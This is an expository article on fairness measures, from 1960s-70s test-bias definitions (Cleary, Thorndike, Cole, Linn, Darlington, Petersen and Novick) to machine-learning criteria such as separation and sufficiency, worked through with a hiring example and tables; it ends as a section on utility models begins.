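# Fairness Measures and the Surveys That Catalogue Them, from Test Bias in the 1960s to Machine Learning

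## What a fairness measure is and what a survey of them does

A fairness measure is a formula proposed as a test of whether a procedure treats groups of people fairly. The procedure may be a college entrance examination, a hiring test or a computer program that predicts which borrowers will repay their loans. In each case someone must decide about people before knowing how they will turn out, and the measure compares the decisions, or the mistakes in them, across groups. Psychologists who worked on educational and employment tests wrote the first such formulas in the 1960s. From the late 2000s, researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn patterns from data, wrote many more and rediscovered several of the old ones. The formulas conflict, and researchers have also written surveys that collect the measures, sort them and try to explain how they differ.

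### One employer, two groups

Suppose an employer gives a test to 200 applicants and hires some of them. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) describes such a situation with four variables. A is a demographic attribute such as race or sex, and people who share a value of A form a group. Y is the target, which the testing literature calls the criterion. It is the outcome the employer wants to predict, in this case whether the person would do the job well (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). R is the test score. D is the decision to hire (D = 1) or reject (D = 0), which the employer usually makes by setting a cutoff on R. "Positive" means only that a variable has the value 1. For a lender the positive outcome may be repayment, but a court's risk tool may code re-arrest as 1, in which case a "positive" is bad for the defendant.

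Suppose the applicants come from two groups of 100, with 50 qualified people in group 1 and 20 in group 2. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose target is positive, so the base rates here are 50% and 20%. The gap could come from unequal schooling or from a bad way of deciding who counts as qualified, and the arithmetic would be the same.

Under the first procedure, Rule I, the employer hires 50 people from group 1, and 40 of them are qualified. Crossing Y with D gives a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix.

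| Group 1, Rule I | Qualified (Y = 1) | Unqualified (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Hired (D = 1) | 40 true positives | 10 false positives |
| Rejected (D = 0) | 10 false negatives | 40 true negatives |

Many fairness measures compare a fraction from one group's table with the same fraction from another's. In the left column, the employer hires 40 of the 50 qualified people, so the true positive rate is 0.8. In the right column, it hires 10 of the 50 unqualified people, so the false positive rate is 0.2. In the top row, 40 of the 50 people hired are qualified, so the positive predictive value is 0.8. In the bottom row, 40 of the 50 people rejected are unqualified, so the negative predictive value is also 0.8. The selection rate is 50 hires out of 100 applicants, or 0.5, and is calculated without using Y.

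Real employers rarely have all the data in the table. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem as "selective labels". The example assumes the employer has full knowledge in order to separate the disagreement about fairness from the problem of missing data.

From group 2, Rule I selects 16 of the 20 qualified people and 16 of the 80 unqualified. The error rates match those of group 1 exactly, at 0.8 and 0.2. But only half of the hires from group 2 can do the job, against four fifths of those from group 1. The base rates produce this gap, as one can see from a formula in *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for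 the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. Then

PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

With p = 0.5 this is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, and with p = 0.2 it is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. Because a smaller share of Group 2 is qualified, the same error rates make a larger share of its hires unqualified.

Under Rule II, the employer adds a second check for group 2 only, which screens out 12 of the 16 unqualified hires and none of the qualified ones.

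| | Group 1, both rules | Group 2, Rule I | Group 2, Rule II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified hires | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Unqualified hires | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% |

Both rules are open to objection. Under Rule II, an unqualified applicant from group 1 gets the job one time in five, while an equally unqualified applicant from group 2 gets it one time in twenty, after a check that nobody in group 1 had to pass. That looks unfair to group 2. Yet under Rule I, half of group 2's hires go on to fail, and managers will notice and unfairly suspect the 16 good ones too. *Classification* describes a similar harm in a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, so that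 the second group acquires a bad track record. Rule II also makes fewer mistakes about group 2 (8 instead of 20) and changes nothing for group 1. But this improvement violates another measure, equal accuracy, which Rule I satisfies with 80% correct decisions in each group. And someone who thinks the gap in base rates is itself the result of injustice may consider lowering group 2's selection rate from 32% to 20% a poor remedy.

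The disagreement is partly about whose viewpoint to take. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that rates computed among people with the same outcome fit the viewpoint of the people being judged, since a qualified applicant wants to know how the employer treats qualified applicants. Rates computed among people with the same decision fit the viewpoint of the employer, who knows the decision but not the outcome when hiring. This explains why each rule has defenders, but it doesn't settle which rule to use.

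### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria. *Classification* reduces them to three conditions on A, Y and R, and acknowledges that this simplifies them somewhat. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same value of".

Independence, R ⊥ A, holds when scores have the same distribution in every group. Applied to decisions, D ⊥ A, it means equal selection rates:

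P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b) for all groups a and b.

Its most common other name is demographic parity. Its definition does not use the target. Neither of the employer's rules satisfies it. To satisfy it while still hiring 50 people from group 1, the employer would have to hire 50 from group 2, and at least 30 of those would be unqualified.

Separation, R ⊥ A | Y, requires that the score be independent of group among people with the same target value. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which many authors call equalized odds. Rule I satisfies separation. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, and both rules satisfy it. The rationale for separation is that Y records something like merit, and people of equal merit should face equal chances. This rationale depends on how well Y records merit.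 If Y is a prejudiced supervisor's rating, equal error rates with respect to that rating do little to show that the decisions are fair.

Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R, reverses the conditioning. It requires that among people with the same score, group membership carries no further information about the target. For decisions, this means that positive and negative predictive values are both equal across groups. Rule II equalizes only the positive predictive values, a condition called predictive parity. Its negative predictive values are 0.8 and 0.95, so a rejected applicant from group 1 is four times as likely to have been qualified as a rejected applicant from group 2. Because the employer's groups have unequal base rates, any rule that makes false positive errors must fail at least one of separation and sufficiency.

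Calibration within groups is a close relative of sufficiency. It holds when, in every group, people with score r turn out positive at rate r:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and group a.

If a score is calibrated within groups, a score of 0.7 means a 70% success rate in every group. Calibration within groups implies sufficiency, and a score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated by replacing each value with the success rate among the people who received it. Applying a cutoff to a calibrated score can still produce decisions whose positive predictive values differ between groups. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5, and everyone above it scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. The positive predictive values are then 0.9 and 0.6.

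Few people who apply these conditions insist on exact equality. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which a practitioner picks a measure, computes it on test data and compares the result with a fixed threshold. One such threshold is the four-fifths rule, under which the lower selection rate must be at least 80% of the higher. Rule I fails at 32/50 = 0.64 and Rule II fails worse at 0.40, although both satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, so the verdict here depends on the choice of measure. Ferrara makes a different criticism, that single figures for small groups are often little more than noise. Group 2 has 20 qualified members, so changing the decision about one of them moves its true positive rate by five percentage points.

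### From a notion to a formula

Operationalisation is social scientists' term for turning an abstract notion into something measurable. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) illustrates it with socioeconomic status, which cannot be observed directly. A researcher may use income as a stand-in, which works tolerably until the sample includes students who earn almost nothing but come from wealthy families. Even measuring height requires decisions, such as whether to include shoes, and standing height may be the wrong quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair.

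Independence, separation and sufficiency are operationalisations in this sense, but fairness is harder to define than height. Jacobs and Wallach argue that it is a contested concept, one whose proper meaning competent users still dispute. Two formulas may therefore conflict because they measure different things, rather than because one of them measures badly. Equal error rates mean that mistakes are equally frequent in both groups, whereas predictive parity means that being selected is equally informative about a person from either group. In the employer's example, more data would not settle whether Rule I or Rule II is fair, because the example already supplies every count.

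Some evidence suggests that the dispute extends beyond researchers. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants chose fairness measures for particular features of the people being assessed. They could pick from eight ready-made measures or define a custom one, and they produced 128 pairings of feature and measure. They chose counterfactual fairness, which asks whether the decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, 31 times, followed by custom measures (28) and equal opportunity (20). Ten participants used three different measures each. The sample is small and the counts are of choices, not people, but more than a fifth of the choices were custom measures. This result fits Narayanan's explanation, in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* (2018), that the number of formulas is growing because computer scientists and statisticians are trying to make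 technical sense of a complex and shifting social understanding of fairness.

### What surveys do with the measures

Even a plain list of fairness measures is useful because there are so many of them. *Classification* ends with a dictionary of 19 entries. It matches each entry to the closest of three families (five to independence, nine to separation and five to sufficiency) and notes whether the match is exact or approximate. Some measures fit none of these families, including those that compare similar individuals and those based on what would have happened if a person had been of another race. Mitchell and colleagues treat these measures separately.

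Much of the work of a survey is translating between different terms and notations. Mitchell and colleagues wrote their catalogue because the field had "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and the inconsistency has persisted. They use S for the score, while *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) uses S for the sensitive attribute, which other authors call A. Separation is also called equalized odds, error rate balance and conditional procedure accuracy. Hutchinson and Mitchell's tables translate carefully between terms, but at one point even they give "sufficiency" as a name for separation, although the word usually refers to a different measure.

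One name can also refer to two formulas. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that some authors use "statistical parity" for the difference between two groups' selection rates, and others for the distance between each group's rate and the overall rate. Under Rule I, the first is 18 percentage points. The overall selection rate is 41%, so the second is 9 points for each group. Both are zero in the same circumstances, but an auditor who tolerates a gap of 10 points would fail the employer under the first formula and pass it under the second.

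Surveys can also compare measures by applying them all to the same case. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) used the German Credit Dataset, which contains 1,000 loan records from 1994 with about 20 attributes each. They trained a standard statistical classifier on 90% of the records and tested whether it discriminated by gender under each definition. Because the data and the classifier stayed the same, differences between the verdicts come from the definitions.

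Some surveys also recommend which measure to use. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, built a flowchart from twelve criteria to lead a developer to a suitable measure for a given context. They did so because the European Union's AI Act imposes duties related to fairness but defines neither fairness nor bias. Such advice is easier to dispute than a list or a translation. Researchers can show by algebra that two names denote one formula, but to recommend Rule I or Rule II to the employer, they must decide what the employer owes to whom, or ask the employer to decide.

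The history of these measures starts with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded institutions. The Act still let employers use professionally developed ability tests, as long as the tests were not "designed, intended or used to discriminate" (U.S. Code, 1995). This raised the question of how to tell whether a test discriminated. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that researchers in educational and employment testing set out to answer it mathematically.

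## Rival definitions of a fair test, 1966 to 1976

T. Anne Cleary proposed the first numerical measure of test bias. She worked for the Educational Testing Service, which develops the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), an American college entrance examination. Colleges used the SAT to predict applicants' grades, and Cleary judged the test by whether those predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group. Over the next ten years, other researchers proposed their own measures. They disagreed about whether fairness concerns the prediction made about a person, the number of places a group receives, or the chance that a capable applicant gets in.

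### Cleary's regression line

A regression line predicts the average outcome at each test score. Suppose a college fits one line to all its students, and the line predicts a grade average of 2.5 for anyone with a certain score. If Black students with that score average 2.7, the line underpredicts their grades. A college that ranks applicants by predicted grades will reject some Black applicants in favour of white applicants who will earn lower grades.

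Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for members of a group if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" about them. Write Ŷ(r) for the prediction from the common line at score r, and E for an average. An unbiased test then satisfies

E[Y | R = r, A = a] = Ŷ(r) for every score r and every group a.

Predicting too high or too low counts as bias, though Cleary thought the word "unfair" best suited predictions that are too low. The measure is close to what later researchers call sufficiency, applied to averages.

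Cleary tried the definition on students at three integrated, state-supported colleges, comparing their college grades with their SAT scores and high school rank. Not all the colleges recorded race, so the data came from an admissions office, a list of Black students from the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. Cleary then used analysis of covariance to test whether the regression lines differed by race. At the two eastern colleges they did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, they did, and the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. By Cleary's definition, the SAT was slightly biased in favour of Black students at that college.

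Three colleges are a small sample, but a larger study had similar results. Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, compared Black and white freshmen at 13 integrated institutions. At many of them, a single prediction equation did not work for both groups. When a college used the equation suited to its white students, however, Black students as a group did about as well as predicted or somewhat worse. Temp found that results varied too much to support a conclusion about all institutions and urged admissions officers to study their own. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that still larger studies later found overprediction too.

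These results don't clear the SAT of bias in every sense. Cleary's measure takes college grades as the standard, and the grades may be biased. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased against Black students but less so than the grades are, in which case the test would appear to favour Black students. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* points out that a biased standard can also make a fair test look unfair. The objection applies to nearly every measure in this decade, because nearly all of them use an outcome such as grades as the standard.

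When the groups' lines do differ, Cleary's definition implies that the college should fit a separate line to each group and admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades, whichever line the prediction comes from. *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection* (Su, 1976) cites a 1951 proof that this procedure gives the admitted class the highest possible average performance. This suits the college, and the procedure also treats individuals alike in one respect, since two applicants with the same predicted grade have the same chance of admission.

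The procedure disadvantages a group whose performance the test predicts poorly. Suppose two groups have the same averages and the same spread on both the test and grades, but scores correlate 0.7 with grades in one group and only 0.2 in the other. In the first group, someone who scores 0.68 standard deviations above average has a predicted grade 0.7 × 0.68, or about 0.48, standard deviations above average. To have the same predicted grade, someone in the second group must score 2.38 standard deviations above average. Roughly one person in four reaches the first score, and fewer than one in a hundred reaches the second. The groups are equally able, but fewer people in the second qualify because the test predicts their grades less accurately.

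### Equal risk for the employer

In 1966, Robert Guion wrote that discrimination in employment is unfair when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. He recognised that nobody can observe a person's probability of success. An employer sees only whether the people it hired succeeded, and needs a statistical model to estimate an applicant's probability of success before hiring.

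Einhorn and Bass supplied such a model in 1971. Let y* be the pass mark on the target, the lowest performance that counts as success, and let c_a be the test cutoff for group a. Their measure requires that

P(Y ≥ y* | R = c_a, A = a) is the same for every group a.

The last person selected from each group must therefore have the same chance of success. To find the cutoffs, an employer needs each group's regression line and its standard error of estimate, which measures how widely actual performance scatters around the line. If performance follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, someone whose predicted performance is half a standard error above the pass mark has about a 70% chance of passing. An employer willing to accept a 30% risk of failure would set each group's cutoff at the test score that predicts this level of performance.

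The Einhorn and Bass rule differs from Cleary's approach only when the scatter around the regression line differs between groups. If two groups share one regression line but the predictions are less precise for one of them, an employer who wants a better than even chance of success must demand a higher score from that group. Cleary's procedure would give both groups the same cutoff. Su shows that Einhorn and Bass's rule minimises selection errors, meaning people hired who fail plus people rejected who would have succeeded. Again the institution benefits most, and the people whom the test predicts badly lose out.

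### Thorndike's constant ratio

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet Cleary's standard and still exclude far more of one group than its later performance would justify. Two groups might share a regression line while the minority group averages one standard deviation lower on the test. If scores correlate 0.5 with grades, the groups' average grades will differ by only half a standard deviation. If half the majority applicants could pass the course, about 31% of the minority applicants could too. But a common cutoff that admits 24% of the majority admits only about 4% of the minority. Minority applicants are then about three fifths as likely as majority applicants to be capable of passing, but less than one fifth as likely to be admitted.

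Nobody in this example has received a mistaken prediction. The gap arises because the test is an imperfect guide to grades, and the groups differ more on the test than on what it predicts. Thorndike thought this unfair to the lower-scoring group as a whole, and proposed to set the cutoffs so that

P(R ≥ c_a | A = a) / P(Y ≥ y* | A = a) is the same for every group a.

Thorndike's definition keeps the ratio of the number selected to the number qualified constant across groups. If 50% of one group and 80% of another could succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. This usually requires different cutoffs for the two groups, which Thorndike accepted because he held that fairness depends on how an institution uses the scores, not on the scores alone. He wrote that fairness based on individuals' predicted performance, as in Cleary's definition, and fairness based on the distribution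 of performance in groups would "always be in conflict". That is nearly right, though the two approaches can recommend the same cutoffs when equal shares of both groups could succeed.

The constant ratio sets how many people are selected from each group, but not which people. In the opening example, 20 of the 100 people in group 2 are qualified. An employer could hire 20 of the 100 by lottery, get about four qualified people, and still satisfy the constant ratio if it hires 50 people from group 1, where 50 are qualified. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, made a related objection while studying the training of air traffic controllers for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The constant ratio doesn't depend on how well the test predicts, so an institution can satisfy it while selecting people with very different chances of success. If minority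 trainees have the worse chances, more of them will drop out later, and people will complain that the training is unfair instead of the selection.

### Equal opportunity, equal success rates and Jones's ranking

Nancy Cole put the capable applicant at the centre. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, argued that applicants who could succeed deserve the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. The measure requires that

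P(R ≥ c_a | Y ≥ y*, A = a) is the same for every group a,

which is to say equal true positive rates. Machine learning researchers later gave this measure the same name that Cole did, equal opportunity.

Cole regarded this measure as a refinement of Thorndike's idea. Thorndike compared the number of places a group received with the number of capable people in it, whereas Cole looked at the share of those capable people who were admitted. Under Cleary's rule, a group loses places when the test predicts badly for it. Cole's rule instead requires the institution to lower the cutoff for that group and admit more of its members, because a poor test misses many capable people. Cole wanted the institution to bear that burden, since it chose the test and could look for a better one, or even use different predictors for different groups.

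In 1973 Robert Linn reviewed the rival models in *Fair Test Use in Selection* and formulated a measure that starts from the people selected:

P(Y ≥ y* | R ≥ c_a, A = a) is the same for every group a.

This means equal positive predictive values, later called predictive parity. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Linn introduced the measure without advocating it. Its appeal, like that of Rule II in the opening example, is that nobody has a statistical reason to doubt the people selected from one group more than those from another.

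Linn's measure averages the chance of success over everyone above the cutoff, while Einhorn and Bass equalise the chance of success of the last person admitted. The two are easy to confuse. Linn himself cited Guion, and Einhorn and Bass, for his measure, which Petersen and Novick later pointed out was a mistake, and Lewis credited it to Einhorn and Bass. In the example used against Cleary, the common cutoff gives a borderline applicant from either group a 66% chance of passing. Among all those admitted, about 74% of the minority students and 76% of the majority students would pass, because more of the majority students score well above the cutoff. The difference is small here, but it grows when one group has many very high scorers and the other has few.

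All the measures with a pass mark treat someone who barely passes and someone who excels as equally successful. Cole acknowledged this and thought it reasonable where an institution rewards minimal competence with a degree or a permanent job. In 1973 Jones proposed a standard that needs no pass mark. It compares two rankings of all candidates, one by test score and one by actual performance. For every number n, a group should have the same share of the top n in both rankings. If group 2 supplies ten of the fifty best workers, for example, it should supply ten of the fifty highest scorers. When n is the number of people who would pass, this amounts to Thorndike's measure with a ratio of one, but Jones's full standard is much more demanding because it must hold for every n. The standard favours a group whose members perform better than their test ranking suggests.

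### Darlington's correlations and the value k

Cleary's definition concerns errors around a line and Thorndike's concerns proportions above a cutoff, so they are hard to compare directly. In 1971, Richard Darlington expressed both in terms of correlations and added two more definitions in the same form. A correlation measures how closely two variables go together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The relevant correlations, written ρ, are group with target (ρ_AY), score with target (ρ_RY), and group with score (ρ_AR). Darlington asked how strongly a fair test may correlate with group, given the other two.

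Cleary's criterion implies that once we know a person's score, group membership has no remaining linear relationship with performance. The correlation between group and performance must then equal the correlation between group and score times the correlation between score and performance, or ρ_AY = ρ_AR × ρ_RY. Dividing by ρ_RY gives the first formula in the table below. In terms of correlations, Thorndike's criterion requires the score to correlate with group exactly as much as performance does. Darlington's third definition swaps score and performance in Cleary's, so that once we know how well a person performs, group should have no remaining linear relationship with the score. Cole later observed that the equal opportunity measure also satisfies this formula, and so gives it a different justification. The fourth definition forbids any correlation between group and score. It is close to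 an older idea that a fair test must give groups equal average scores, which Thorndike had rejected because groups may differ in what the test measures.

Suppose the target correlates 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. If the two groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.2 means that their average performance differs by 0.4 standard deviations. The definitions then allow very different gaps in average test scores.

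| Definition | Required ρ_AR | Value here | Gap in average scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Cleary | ρ_AY / ρ_RY | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (2) Thorndike | ρ_AY | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (3) No link between group and score once the target is known | ρ_AY × ρ_RY | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (4) No link between group and score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gap of 0.4 standard deviations in test scores, equal to the gap in performance, satisfies definition 2 but is half the size definition 1 requires and twice the size definition 3 requires. Thorndike's value is always the geometric mean of the values on either side of it (0.2 is the square root of 0.4 × 0.1). Darlington did not expect this middle position to win support, remarking that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

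The first three definitions agree if the test predicts perfectly, since multiplying or dividing by 1 changes nothing. All four agree if group and target are uncorrelated. These two cases did little to resolve the dispute, because real tests predict imperfectly and the dispute was about groups that do differ on the target.

Oddly, under Cleary's definition (definition 1), the worse a test predicts, the more strongly it must correlate with group to count as fair. If ρ_AY is 0.2, lowering ρ_RY from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the required ρ_AR from 0.4 to 0.8. At a ρ_RY of 0.1, the required correlation would be 2, which is impossible, so no test that predicts this poorly can be fair. Under definition 3, a worse test must correlate less with group. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the formulas for definitions 1 and 3 match the original criteria only if group, score and target follow a joint normal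 distribution, a condition that Darlington did not mention.

Darlington rejected all four as complete accounts of fairness. An institution might value a more diverse class as well as high grades, and Darlington wanted it to state how much. Let C be 0 for a minority applicant and 1 for a majority applicant. The institution chooses a number k such that it regards a minority applicant who will perform at level Y as no less desirable than a majority applicant who will perform at level Y + k. It then selects the people with the highest predicted values of

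Y − kC.

If k is half a grade point, a minority applicant expected to average 2.5 ranks equal with a majority applicant expected to average 3.0. If k is zero, the institution selects on predicted performance alone, as under Cleary's rule. Darlington called the result "culturally optimum" and treated the choice of k as a policy decision. The procedure benefits whichever group the institution has decided to favour, and anyone can see from k by how much. It fits one slope to both groups, however, and Su found that when the slopes differ, the cutoffs can differ considerably from those the chosen k implies. Using a separate line for each group largely fixes the problem, Su found.

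### One hundred places

By 1973 there were enough definitions to warrant a survey. Flaugher's *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (1973) explained four of them (Cleary's, Cole's, Thorndike's and Darlington's) in nontechnical language. Cole's report had already shown which applicants would be admitted under each definition.

Cole imagined a college with 100 places and 500 applicants, 100 from a minority group and 400 from the majority. Scores and performance are normally distributed in each group, and the college knows the averages, spreads and correlations from past experience. It sets a cutoff for each group so as to fill exactly 100 places, and the definition of fairness determines how many places go to each group. For Darlington's model, Cole set k at half a standard deviation in favour of the minority. Cole left quota models out of the calculations because they fix each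 group's share in advance and could therefore produce any division.

The cases differ in how many applicants could succeed and in how well the test predicts.

| Case | Could succeed: minority, majority | Score-target correlation: minority, majority |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50% | 0.5, 0.5 |
| B | 31%, 50% | 0.5, 0.5 |
| C | 50%, 50% | 0.2, 0.7 |
| D | 16%, 50% | 0.4, 0.6 |
| E | 16%, 50% | 0.6, 0.4 |

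In Case A the minority applicants score lower on the test but perform just as well, so a common line would underpredict their performance. Critics of testing had worried most about this situation. According to Cole, studies of college admissions rarely found it, and situations like B to E were much more common. Su reproduces each model's cutoffs. Converted into whole numbers of people, these cutoffs divide the places as follows, with minority places first.

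| Case | Cleary | Einhorn and Bass | Darlington | Thorndike | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 | 46 / 54 | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 |
| B | 4 / 96 | 4 / 96 | 20 / 80 | 13 / 87 | 16 / 84 |
| C | 1 / 99 | 0 / 100 | 41 / 59 | 20 / 80 | 27 / 73 |
| D | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 5 / 95 | 7 / 93 | 17 / 83 |
| E | 2 / 98 | 2 / 98 | 3 / 97 | 7 / 93 | 10 / 90 |

In Case A, every model except Darlington's gives the same result once the college corrects for the lower minority scores, because equal shares of the two groups could succeed and the test predicts equally well for both. Thorndike's objection started from Case B. The two groups there share a regression line, so Cleary's rule sets one cutoff for everybody, and only four minority applicants clear it. Thorndike's rule requires a minority selection rate 0.617 times that of the majority, the ratio of 31% to 50%, which raises the number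 of minority places to 13.

Case C uses the two correlations from the earlier example of a test that works badly for one group. The groups are equally capable, yet the minority gets no places under Einhorn and Bass's rule. Thorndike's rule selects 20% of each group. Cole's gives the minority 27 places, a higher selection rate than the majority's 18%, because the college has to admit more minority applicants to find the same proportion of the capable ones. Equal base rates make the definitions agree in Darlington's formulas, but not here. Those formulas use a single score-target correlation for everyone, so they do not cover a test that predicts well for one group and badly for another.

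In Case D, 16 of the 100 minority applicants could succeed, but neither Cleary's rule nor Einhorn and Bass's admits anyone from the group. Darlington's rule, the only one with an explicit preference for the minority, admits five, while Cole's admits 17. In Case E, the test works better for the minority group, but because of the difference in group averages, Cleary's rule still admits only two minority applicants, compared with ten under Cole's.

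Cole maintained that the equal opportunity rule did the institution little harm. Compared with Einhorn and Bass's rule, it lowers the expected success rate of everyone admitted from 88% to 81% in Case C and from 81% to 75% in Case D, and by less in the other cases. The groups differ greatly, however. On Cole's own assumptions, only about a third of the 17 minority students admitted in Case D would succeed, compared with about five sixths of the majority students. The cutoff that gives capable minority applicants a fair chance therefore also admits roughly twice as many minority students who will fail as who will succeed. When writing about quotas and Darlington's model, Cole warned that the good done by selecting people must be weighed against the harm of failure on a large scale, and this warning also applies to the equal opportunity rule in Case D.

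Cole recommended the rule anyway, especially for public colleges and government agencies, where it seemed hard to justify putting the institution's interest in successful students above the rights of capable applicants. The calculations show how much each side would give up, but they can't determine whose claim should come first.

Thorndike's and Cole's rules help the group with the lower scores, whether or not that group is the minority. Cole also ran the cases in the table with the groups' data exchanged, so that the minority did better. In Case B, the minority then gets 46 places under Cleary's rule, 29 under Thorndike's and 24 under Cole's. Petersen and Novick objected to Thorndike's and Cole's rules partly for this reason. Su reports that they gave the example of Japanese and Chinese American applicants who outscored white applicants, and for whom the two rules would make admission harder.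 This is a serious defect if an institution wants to compensate a disadvantaged minority, but it is what one should expect if the purpose is to give equal chances to equally capable people.

### Measures that can and cannot hold together

Three of these measures are tied together by simple algebra. Write TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives in a group. Thorndike's ratio divides the people selected by the people qualified, so

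(TP + FP) / (TP + FN) = [TP / (TP + FN)] ÷ [TP / (TP + FP)] = TPR / PPV.

Thorndike's constant ratio is therefore the true positive rate (Cole's measure) divided by the positive predictive value (Linn's). If two of the three are equal across groups, the third must be too, provided that each group has some true positives. In the opening example, Rule I gives both groups a true positive rate of 0.8 but positive predictive values of 0.8 and 0.5. The ratios are 0.8/0.8 = 1 in group 1 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in group 2, so Rule I meets Cole's definition but not Thorndike's or Linn's. Under Rule II, both rates are 0.8 in both groups, so it meets all three definitions.

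Rule II satisfies several measures at once even though the base rates are 50% and 20%. This doesn't contradict Darlington's result, which concerned correlations across the whole range of scores, with one correlation between score and target. Rule II makes a single yes-or-no decision, and its additional check makes selection more accurate in group 2 than in group 1. An employer with one test and no additional check would have much less room to satisfy several measures at once.

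Lewis looked for a statistical reason to prefer one of these three measures. He generated artificial test scores for 100 samples of 1,000 people and randomly assigned 100 people in each sample to a "minority". Because both groups came from the same population, the test was fair by construction and any difference between them was due to chance. All three measures identified the test as fair about equally well, and Lewis found "no compelling statistical reason" to choose among them. The experiment could not have shown much more, since the measures conflict only when the groups really differ.

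In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness, with a lead article by Petersen and Novick. They noticed that each measure covers only some of the people affected and has a converse that covers the others. Cole's measure requires that capable applicants have equal chances of selection, and its converse requires that incapable applicants have equal chances of rejection. The converse of Linn's measure requires that equal shares of the people rejected would have failed, and the converse of Thorndike's compares the number rejected with the number unqualified. Someone who accepts a measure has little reason to refuse its converse. Yet a procedure can satisfy the measure and violate the converse, and Petersen and Novick concluded that Thorndike's and Cole's models contradicted themselves.

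Rule II, for example, satisfies Cole's measure but not its converse, because the rule's extra check screens out unqualified applicants from group 2 only. It satisfies Linn's measure but not its converse, because its negative predictive values differ between the groups. Thorndike's measure is the only one it satisfies along with the converse, because Rule II hires exactly as many people from each group as are qualified, and therefore rejects exactly as many as are not.

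The obvious fix is to require a measure and its converse together, and Petersen and Novick were apparently the first to write down these pairs. Cole's measure and its converse together require equal true positive and true negative rates, a condition now called separation or equalized odds. Linn's measure and its converse together require equal positive and negative predictive values, which is sufficiency for a yes-or-no decision. Petersen and Novick recommended neither pair because they thought either could hold only in unusual circumstances. In particular, they claimed that equal true positive and true negative rates require equal base rates.

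Rule I is a counterexample to that claim. Its true positive and true negative rates are both 0.8 in each group, although the base rates differ. Hutchinson and Mitchell also identify the flaw in Petersen and Novick's reasoning. Adding more unqualified people to a group changes neither rate, as long as the employer keeps treating qualified and unqualified people the same way as before. Cole's Case B is a less exact example. The cutoffs that equalise the true positive rates at 32% also produce false positive rates of about 9% in both groups, although 31% of one group and 50% of the other could succeed.

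The two predictive values can also match across groups without equal base rates. If group 2 had 32 qualified people instead of 20, the employer could hire 20 people, 16 of them qualified, and reject 80, 64 of them unqualified. Both predictive values would then be 0.8, the same as in group 1. With only 20 qualified people, the employer could not match both values. If four fifths of the people it hired and one fifth of those it rejected were qualified, hiring anyone would bring the number of qualified people in the group above 20.

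When base rates are unequal, no procedure that makes false positive errors can satisfy both pairs at once, as the opening example showed. Petersen and Novick were right that even one pair is hard to satisfy in practice. In Cole's set-up, a college can choose one cutoff for each of two groups. Filling 100 places and satisfying one fairness equation together determine both cutoffs, so a second equation will hold only by luck. To satisfy both equations reliably, the college needs a better predictor for one of the groups or must give up filling exactly 100 places.

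## Why test researchers stopped looking for one formula

New quantitative definitions of test fairness stopped appearing after the special issue of March 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell write that research into such definitions "seems to have come to a halt", which is slightly too strong, since Lewis was still comparing three of the measures in 1979. Some of the leading researchers had concluded that choosing between formulas was a choice between values that they could not make using statistics. Others turned to the fairness of single test questions. Meanwhile, courts, agencies and Congress made their own rules.

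### Utilities for the four outcomes

After showing that a measure can conflict with its own converse, Petersen and Novick proposed a solution in the same journal issue. Under their proposal, an institution assigns a number, called a utility, to each of the four possible outcomes, then chooses the cutoffs that maximize total expected utility. Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, worked out the mathematics for the case in which only success or failure matters, not the degree of success.

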